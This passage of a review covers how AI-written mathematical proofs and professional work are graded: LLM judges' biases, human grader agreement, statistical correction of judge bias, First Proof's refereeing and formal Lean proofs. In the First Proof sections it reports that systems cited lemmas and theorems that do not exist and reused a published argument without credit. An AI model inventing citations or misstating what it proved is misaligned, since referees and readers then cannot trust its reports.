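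In complex analysis, some judges were too harsh. DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps, while the models marked them down. A judge can therefore be too lenient in one subject and too strict in another, so making it stricter everywhere would not correct its scores in both.

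Some of the generous marks are hard to defend. Experts gave 0 to attempts that ended in a software error message instead of a proof, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several such attempts 0.25 or 0.5, partly for restating the problem correctly. These marks raise the average score without affecting the pass rate. Other mistakes do affect the pass rate, as in a graph theory problem where the result requires the graph to be connected. An expert gave 0.5 to proofs that never assumed this, while a Claude judge gave one of them 0.9 and praised its structure.

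The judges had to give a score before explaining it, so their explanations may not be the reasons for their scores. Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that dense notation raised some judges' scores. For Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, scores correlated with the density of mathematical markup, but only at about 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The judges were still lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of a score.

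The researchers also conclude that the judges largely ignored which rubric they were given. When GPT-5.2 Pro switched to the course-specific rubric, its correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak evidence, because the experts had not used that rubric. A judge that followed it perfectly should have moved away from their scores, while the correlation would not have changed for a judge that ignored it. To test the conclusion, experts would have had to grade a sample under the course-specific rubric too.

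### Do mathematicians agree with one another?

A model judge's disagreement with a person means little unless we know how often two people disagree. People can disagree very often when marking ordinary homework. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) had two people independently mark 65 answers to first-year exercises at Imperial College London from 0 to 5. They gave the same mark to 32.3% of the answers and differed by at least two marks on 27.7%. The researchers cite a small earlier study in which four professors disagreed more about how serious an error was than about whether it was there.

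Agreement is higher when graders choose from a few categories. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a Princeton course. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant chose the same category for 86.7% of the parts. When they disagreed, one of them had often missed an error.

A system built on o3-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, agreed with the graduate assistants on 67.3% of the parts and with the undergraduates on 62.7%. On the last part, the assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only a third of the time. It usually found the real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did, and it penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. This strictness is the opposite of the leniency in QEDBench. The difference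 may have several causes, since the studies used different models and rubrics, but one may be that judges give models' polished proofs the benefit of the doubt more readily than students' rougher ones.

Length may also affect agreement. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experienced graders judged proofs by five models of 11 graduate problems in graph theory. The average kappa over the three pairs of graders was 0.68 when the models answered directly and 0.61 when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.48 for one pair and rose from 0.69 to 0.83 for another. With 55 proofs in each condition, changes of this size may be mostly noise.

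The graders said that very long answers were hard to follow. One Gemini model's proofs averaged 3,976 words when it answered directly and 7,611 when it reasoned step by step. The grading procedure may also have added to the disagreement. Graders first gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each decided which of their own scores to count as correct, so two graders could both give a proof 0.5 and still record opposite verdicts.

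Human graders agreed most in a study with a more detailed protocol. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had two qualified mathematicians grade 180 model-written solutions to textbook problems, mostly proofs, with reference solutions available. The mathematicians agreed on 89.4% of the verdicts (kappa 0.77), but when both rejected a solution, they chose the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time. Raters of physics traces and agents' logs also agree much more on whether something is wrong than on where the error is.

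The model judge in that study, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each solution eight times and rejected it if any reading found a substantive error. Its verdicts matched the human ones 85.9% of the time. The rule was too strict when only one of the eight readings found an error, since people accepted 68.4% of those solutions. Accepting them would have raised agreement by about three percentage points, close to the rate at which two people agreed with each other. The exact figures call for some caution because the paper estimates that 42.3% of solutions passed all eight readings, while the models it tested had pass rates from 13% to 44%.

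| Study | What people graded | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gohr and colleagues | Homework, marks from 0 to 5 | 32.3% exact, 72.3% within one mark | – |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Homework, rubric categories | 86.7% | 62.7% to 67.3% |
| Nader and colleagues | Model proofs, correct or not | Kappa 0.48 to 0.83 | Kappa 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Fang and colleagues | Model solutions, correct or not | 89.4%, kappa 0.77 | 85.9% |

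Human grades are therefore most reliable when they are yes-or-no verdicts under a clear protocol. On a fine scale, a model judge could disagree with one mathematician about as often as a second mathematician would. QEDBench's experts used six scores, but they had a separate rubric for each problem and a third reader for disagreements, both of which should have made their final scores more consistent than a single homework mark.

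### Cheap judges with a proof to compare

A judge may not need to be very capable if it can see a correct proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open-weight models and two frontier models on 200 olympiad proofs that people had already marked. Each model was given the problem, a reference solution and the proof to judge. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

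The ranking of the four models means little. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on a larger set of 1,000 proofs. The third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, went from worst to best on a different set of proofs. But these checks did not change the main result that two of the three cheap models were about as good as the frontier models at deciding whether a proof should pass.

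That makes them adequate substitutes for an expensive model, but not necessarily for a mathematician. Even among the proofs that all three cheap models approved, human graders had failed about one in seven. Most of these 45 proofs were borderline. The graders had given 32 of them a 4 or 5 out of 7, while the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

The result also depends on having a reference proof, and a new theorem has neither a reference proof nor a rubric. Grayzel cites work in which cheap judges without a reference proof were about 10% less accurate than frontier models. QEDBench's judges got a rubric, which often outlines the expected argument, so differences in the material judges received may explain some of the gap between their kappas and GPT-OSS-120B's 0.72.

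### Correcting many automatic grades with a few human ones

A biased judge can still be useful if people measure its bias. Suppose Llama 4 Maverick grades 10,000 proofs and passes 90.2% of them. This pass rate is more than 20 percentage points too high. Grading another 10,000 proofs would not help, because it would reduce only the sampling error, which is already about 0.6 points.

Now suppose that experts grade a random 200 of the proofs. The judge passed 180 of these and the experts pass 135, so the judge is 22.5 points too generous. Subtracting this from 90.2% gives 67.7%. In general, with *j* for the judge's grade and *h* for the human one:

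estimate = average of *j* over all *N* outputs + average of (*h* − *j*) over the *n* outputs that people graded

On average, the first term equals the judge's mean grade and the second equals the human mean minus the judge's mean. Adding them cancels the judge's mean and leaves the human mean, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. This requires people to grade a random sample of the proofs. If they grade only suspicious ones, the difference they measure will not apply to the rest.

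How much work this saves depends on the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another. If the two averages come from separate samples, their variances add:

variance of the estimate = Var(*j*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *j*)/*n*

Automatic grades are cheap, so *N* can be large enough to make the first part negligible. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(*h*)/*n*. The judge therefore helps only if *h* − *j* varies less than *h* does. Expanding the variance of the difference shows when this happens:

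Var(*h* − *j*) = Var(*h*) + Var(*j*) − 2 Cov(*h*, *j*)

The covariance, which measures how much the two grades rise and fall together, has to be more than half the judge's variance. This condition does not depend on the size of the judge's bias. If a judge added exactly 0.1 to every score, a single human grade would be enough to correct all of its scores.

The variance of pass-or-fail grades with a pass rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the experts' grades have a variance of 0.677 × 0.323 = 0.219. If the judge passes every proof the experts pass, *h* − *j* is −1 for the 22.5% of proofs that only the judge passes and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174. This is 80% of 0.219, so the correction saves only about a fifth of the human grades. To estimate the pass rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, experts would need to grade about 744 proofs instead of 933.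 At 44 minutes per proof, that saves 139 hours of grading and leaves 546.

The assumption is too favorable to Llama 4 Maverick. According to its published error rates, the model also rejected about 2% of the proofs that experts accepted, which is enough to reduce the saving to 5%.

### Giving the judge less weight

The method is older than model judges. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied it to automatic scores for summaries and answers to questions. They used a statistical technique called control variates, which multiplies the automatic score by a weight *w* in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and the best choice is

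*w* = Cov(*h*, *j*) / Var(*j*)

With this weight, the remaining variance is (1 − *r*²) × Var(*h*)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human grades needed for the same precision by a fraction *r*². They proved that no unbiased method could do better in their setting, but using the metrics of the time reduced the cost by only 7% to 13%.

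In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues generalised the approach. For an average, their original method is the unweighted formula above. They also showed how to correct other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and how to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid when the predictions are bad. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight from the data.

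The published error rates give these savings for pass-rate estimates:

| Judge | Human grades saved, full weight | Human grades saved, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 19% | 32% |
| Grayzel's three cheap judges, all must pass | 47% | 53% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate in QEDBench was the closest to the experts', but its verdicts would save the least work if used without a weight. Its errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the pass rate, but they still make individual verdicts less informative.

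Finer scores can preserve more information than a verdict. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores, which implies that using them could reduce the expert grading needed to estimate the average score by up to 48%. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the combined marks of three judges and human marks on 90 olympiad proofs, which would reduce the grading needed by 64%.

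*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a different approach and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, *T* is the share of good proofs that the judge passes and *F* the share of bad ones:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

For Llama 4 Maverick, *T* is about 0.975 and *F* is 0.748, which gives 0.154/0.227, or 68%. If *F* were 0.72, the result would be 71%. When a judge treats good and bad proofs almost alike, the denominator is small and magnifies any error in *T* or *F*. People therefore still have to grade enough proofs to measure both rates well.

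The same method allows the error rates to differ between groups of outputs, which QEDBench suggests is necessary. If a judge is too lenient in combinatorics and too strict in complex analysis, a correction measured on combinatorics would make the complex analysis scores less accurate. Researchers also cannot assume that a correction measured on one model's proofs will work for another's, so to compare two models fairly, they need human grades for a random sample of each model's proofs.

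The correction also estimates the average human grade, not the share of proofs that are actually correct. If experts overlook a tenth of the faulty proofs, the corrected pass rate will include those proofs, however many automatic grades are used. The correction doesn't change individual grades either, so in the example about 2,250 of the 10,000 proofs would still have passed wrongly.

### At most two for one

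Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

The reason is easiest to see with pass-or-fail grades. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems. A judge that passed every answer would grade 90 correctly. Compared with that, a judge grades one more answer correctly each time it rejects a wrong answer, and one fewer each time it rejects a right one. So a judge with an accuracy of at most 90% must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

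The best such judge would reject all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so it saves 44% of the human grades. For a model that fails a share *f* of the problems, the same calculation gives a maximum of

(1 − 2*f*) / (2 − 2*f*)

This approaches but never reaches one half as the model's failures become rare. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments.

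Grayzel's judges can save 53% because the limit does not apply to them. Together they agreed with people on 87.9% of the proofs, while only 34.1% of the proofs had passed. The judges, who had a reference proof, were therefore much better at judging than the solvers were at proving.

In QEDBench, experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, the strongest solver. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge, agreed with the experts on about 82% of all the proofs. If the judge was no more accurate on Gemini's proofs, then passing all of them would have matched the experts more often than the judge did, and mathematicians would still have to supply more than half of the grades they would need without the judge.

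## Refereeing AI proofs of research mathematics

QEDBench's experts had a rubric for every problem, but a mathematician checking a new result has none and may be the first person to read the proof. The First Proof project has tested AI systems under similar conditions since February 2026. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so a system cannot look up the solution.

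### A week without graders

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions as the first batch of *First Proof*, all of which they could answer with proofs of about five pages or less. They kept their own answers encrypted until 13 February, about a week later. They set no formal grading scheme. A question could have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert would have to read each answer.

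AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, but the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet". They also could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. OpenAI said it had used "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested that its model retry promising strategies. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes this account and points out that the rules did not allow such help.

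Better grading could have dealt with only one of these problems. Graders cannot tell from a proof whether a person or a model chose its strategy, so the organisers also had to control how the systems ran.

### Verdicts modelled on a journal's

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine the results: ProofCouncil (from a team mainly at ETH Zürich), Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton).

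The ten problems had known proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, their contributors tried them on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and no model solved any of them. The results therefore cover only problems that these models had failed to solve in a quick attempt, and such problems may be harder than the average lemma in a research paper.

The grading worked as follows:

1. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger.
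2. They assigned two or three referees to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. The 30 referees were specialists whom the problems' authors had suggested.
3. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgements.
4. Each referee recommended one of four verdicts, giving most weight to correctness, and commented on novelty, exposition and citations.
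5. The editors read the reports and settled on a single verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix |
| Reject | A strategy that cannot clearly be saved |

The first two verdicts counted as passing. When referees were unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the editors asked them to suppose that a mathematician in the field had fixed it. The gap was minor if the referee was confident that nobody would need to review the correction. Competition graders face a similar question about skipped steps, but here the answer depended on whether someone would have to read the proof again.

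First Proof's verdicts have the same names as a journal's but slightly different meanings. Journal editors often judge importance first and check correctness later, according to interviews cited in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs. First Proof put correctness first, and its editors told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations.

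As a result, ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about Möbius bands passed with minor revisions, even though it adapted a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing it. The editors write that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission like this immediately.

### What the referees found

The referees graded 39 solutions, because server errors stopped ProofCouncil from submitting one. Seventeen passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Counting the published verdicts gives these results for each system:

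| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Momus may have been capable of more, since its team reported technical faults that corrupted at least four calls.

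One problem shows why comparing results with a gold answer would not have been enough. Weights that add up to 1 are each included independently with probability *p*. The task is to find the values of *p* for which, whatever the weights are, the included total is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The value *p* = 0.6 fails because, with two weights of 0.5, the total reaches 0.6 only if both are included, which has a probability of 0.36.

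Whether the inequality holds is unknown for many values of *p* below 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem had a new proof, but it covered only values up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and gave counterexamples for nearly every value above 1/3. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

Both referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution. It claimed to settle every value up to 1/3, but it relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited, and one of them was close to an open conjecture. A grader who looked only at how much each solution claimed would have wrongly ranked this one above the other.

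False citations were also the main flaw in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a geometry problem by Larry Guth. It cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. One referee wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". The deduction was sound, so a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

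Some errors were subtler. In a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, a technical term that allows a negligible set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem using a different method from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees judged its proof essentially flawless, but the human solution could have given them only limited help in checking it.

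According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the solutions often covered routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. A referee who spends time on each part in proportion to its length will therefore spend too little on the parts most likely to be wrong.

### How often the referees disagreed

Abouzaid and colleagues published the referees' recommendations in a colour-coded table but did not calculate an agreement rate. The editors' summaries describe a split over the verdict for only two of the 39 solutions, both by ProofCouncil. For the first, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other chose "minor revisions". For the second, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Neither split affected whether the solution passed.

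This suggests much closer agreement than among the mathematicians who marked homework at Imperial College London, but the summaries may leave out some disagreements because the editors wrote them to explain a single verdict.

The referees were also less independent than two people grading separately. In the second disputed case, ProofCouncil had relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalise linear independence. One of its citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how to prove it. Discussions like this can improve a verdict, but the resulting agreement is weaker evidence of what each referee would have noticed alone.

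As in the Open Proof Corpus, referees could agree about a proof and still all miss an error. First Proof reduced this risk by using specialists, and it published the solutions and referee reports so that others could find mistakes.

Choosing specialists as referees made it harder to keep them anonymous. One referee complained that UCLA's solution to the Möbius problem cited older papers but not the referee's own. The editors remark that readers can deduce who wrote the complaint. The missing paper was by Schwartz, who had also set the problem. He was unusually well placed to recognise his own argument, down to the labels T, B, D and H, but he also had a personal interest in being credited. The final verdict was still minor revisions, in line with the rule that poor citations alone could not fail a solution.

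### How long a report takes

The paper doesn't report how many hours the referees worked, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. With two or three referees each, the 39 solutions needed 78 to 117 reports, or about three to four per referee. If the referees did all of this in two eight-hour days, each report took four to six hours. The Open Proof Corpus judges averaged 15 competition proofs a day, or about half an hour each.

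Four to six hours probably overestimates the reading time alone, because the meeting also included discussion and the referees read several solutions to the same problem. Even so, the refereeing took a lot of time for proofs that cost little to produce. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost about $12 each on average. The referees received modest research funding, but the paper does not report the amount.

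Fixing a flawed proof can take longer than judging it. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras received major revisions, and one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

### A penalty for wrong proofs

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. *Third Batch* (2026) reports that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This was a clear improvement on the second batch, in which "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a missing citation.

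The new rules also aimed to reduce the time referees lose on wrong proofs. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of an incorrect one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, an unanswered problem scored 0, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

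Suppose that a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that has a probability *q* of being right can expect this score if it submits:

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

This is positive only when *q* is more than one half, so a system should otherwise submit nothing. Without the penalty, submitting something would always be the better choice.

Only Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left problems unanswered. The last column below shows what each system would have scored if referees had given 1 to every correct solution and −1 to all other solutions. The actual scores were averages over referees and could fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

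| System | Submitted | Correct | Total at 1 or −1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean, another harness, solved one more problem than Siege but would rank below Siege under this scoring because it also submitted six wrong proofs. First Proof's headline results don't show this difference because they count only correct answers. Because Siege left five problems unanswered, the referees had 10 to 15 fewer reports to write.

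The penalty is still only a rough measure of the burden on referees, because it depends on how wrong a proof is, not on how long the error takes to find. In the second batch, Momus's solution to Guth's problem stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that enlarging all the lengths by a factor *c* multiplied one side by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so the inequalities could not hold at every size. The solution that relied on the doubtful fact about matroids was closer to a correct proof, so a correctness score would penalise it less, but it took far more of the referees' time.

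Averages can also hide disagreement. Two referees who both give 0 have the same average as two who give 1 and −1, but only the second pair disagrees about whether the proof is right.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's two seem to include the problem it could not submit in June, since only six of its solutions passed then. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* had given the best system's June result as "six or seven".

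The cost of generating proofs fell much faster than the work of reading them. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 in total, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's had cost in June, but First Proof again needed 30 experts for two days. The experts also had to read ten solutions, all with major errors, from Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3 and cost about $2,000 to run.

Scores for writing and citation were lower than those for correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. A badly explained proof is harder for referees to check, even if it is correct.

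Other researchers can reuse First Proof's problems but not its referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested another system on the third batch and had a language model compare the system's results with the published answers. The paper acknowledges that these grades "are statement-level comparisons and not proof reviews", so they cannot be compared with First Proof's scores.

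### More proofs than referees can read

On 6 October 2026, two days before First Proof's referees met, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. If two referees per problem each spent four to six hours on a report, refereeing one solution to each problem would take about 3,000 to 4,500 hours. This assumes the proofs are no harder to read than First Proof's, which had a page limit.

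DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that releases on this scale will overwhelm the process by which mathematicians come to trust a result. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised, generalised and used it. This process depends on human attention, which is limited, so in their view a flood of unreadable proofs makes the valuable ones harder to find.

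Some referees already refuse to read certain proofs. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist with no mathematical training, submitted a long paper on a well-known problem about magic squares. The referee did not look for an error and suggested that Fukui formalise the argument in Lean, a proof checker, which moved the work of finding any error to the author. The referee explained that such papers almost always contain a subtle error and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. When Fukui formalised the argument with the help of AI agents, the process revealed that the paper had assumed a crucial claim without proving it.

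Formal proofs could spare referees much of the work in OpenAI's release too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof, leaving about 216 without one. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

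### Is it the right theorem?

How much work remains after a formal check depends on whether mathematicians have already agreed on a formal statement. They had already agreed on one for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui reports that dozens of people rebuilt it on their own computers within a day, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, then certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

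Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Other people had written that statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a weaker one that was easier to prove. Most of the human judgement about what the statement should be was made then.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory required much more of that judgement afterwards. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI had proved that the theory's quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara announced in its *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* that the physicist David Gross would chair a group to interpret the result. The group's committee of five accepted the proof in November.

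In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

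A valid proof can establish less than was claimed. For example, suppose someone claims to have constructed a square but proves only that the shape has four equal sides. The proof may be flawless, and the shape may really be a square, but every other rhombus also has four equal sides. A stronger test would also require right angles.

A definition can have the same weakness. If the formal file defines "square" as a shape with four equal sides, a theorem that a square exists will look right to anyone who reads only its last line. A reviewer therefore has to trace every term in the statement back to its definition. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

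This part of the work takes much less time than reading the whole proof, since a reviewer can ignore how the proof proceeds once the statement is fixed. It also requires different expertise. Someone who knows Lean can understand a definition, but it may take a physicist to notice that it leaves out a property every physicist would expect.

The committee also checked whether the formal version matched the informal proof written for people. If the two differ, as in the example from Bastounis and colleagues, people who read the informal proof could learn something false even though the theorem is true.

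### What is new, and who deserves credit

A proof checker does not check attribution, so it would accept the argument that systems took from Schwartz as readily as an original one. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its construction rests. This did not affect whether the theorem was true, but it did affect how much of the work could be credited to OpenAI's system.

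People judging novelty have to know the literature well enough to notice what is missing. First Proof's referees recognised that one solution to the heat equation problem only re-proved a known result. They also saw that ProofCouncil's solution to the problem about weights reinvented a special case of a known conjecture. If ProofCouncil had identified the conjecture, it could have used a published theorem to cover all values of *p* up to 10^−46, as the human solution did.

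Referees of the computability theory problem complained that two solutions did not cite Dan Turetsky, whose technique was very similar. They thought it likely that the systems had encountered this work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of one of Turetsky's papers, but they phrased their criticism conditionally. A missing citation is a fault even if the system did not copy, because readers need to know where an idea has appeared before. Similarity does not always prove copying, but a system's published logs might help show whether it found the idea independently.

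People also have to work out why a theorem is true. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper because he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and did not want to post an enormous, unreadable document. Within a week, others had produced a version about 150 times shorter, at 112,827 lines. One early guide for human readers ran to 265 pages but left 13 assumptions unproved. Fukui notes that mathematicians had still not accepted the proof in the fuller sense of having read and absorbed it. This partly supports DeMillo and Lipton, but how quickly the proof was shortened also suggests that a formal proof can be a starting point for understanding.

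The Yang–Mills committee had to decide whether others could start this work before it had finished its own. It initially withheld OpenAI's material, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) described growing pressure from mathematicians to publish. The committee planned to release the Lean proof first and the 1,147-page written one later.

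Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets readers see the material together with an account of what it establishes. Such an account could explain, for example, the weak first theorem and the missing credit. But withholding a proof prevents other experts from finding its faults, and a committee of five cannot know all the relevant literature. The committee concluded that the physics community should set the policy, not the group that applies it. Until the community does, the committee will not delay releases. On 25 November it published all the remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about.

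## Judging professional work and research proposals

Business plans and research proposals have no single right answer, so competent professionals may disagree about which of two is better. Often they cannot justify their preference by pointing to a specific error, as a referee can when rejecting a proof. To set a standard for such work, evaluators can ask professionals to compare finished pieces, ask experts to write down in advance what a good answer contains, or collect experts' preferences and test whether a model predicts them.

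### Comparing work without knowing who made it

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. The models had to produce work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the same. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices.

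The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They passed an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The paper describes the graders only as additional experts in the occupation.

Removing the labels did not fully hide where the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers removed model names from the files but kept the style, since changing it would have changed the work being graded. Graders could therefore sometimes have recognized AI work and let their opinion of AI affect their grades.

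Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they judged it, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task. Each model made three attempts at each task and three people graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that would be about a year of full-time work, or less if graders ranked several models' work together.

The time spent judging also removes most of the time a model saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than a professional. Suppose the professional reviews its attempt for 109 minutes and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where the attempt isn't better than human work:

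4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 11% less than doing the task without the model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original tests, where graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Since layout can sway raters, a single win rate may combine appearance and accuracy. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards".

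A win rate does not show how serious the losses are. Other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged its work bad or worse, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. In most of the rest, they judged it usable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of all the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work.

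### How much the graders agreed

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models. A tie counted as half agreement with either verdict.

These agreement rates are inflated because graders usually preferred the human's work. The published win rates of four OpenAI models average 29%. Ignoring ties, a grader who always chose the human's work would have agreed with the experts on those models about 71% of the time. Chance agreement at that win rate is 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.59, so Cohen's kappa would be about 0.29 for two experts and 0.17 for the automatic grader. These values are rough, since graders could declare ties and the agreement rates also cover other companies' models. But they are low enough that one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence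 of its quality.

### Writing the standard before the answer

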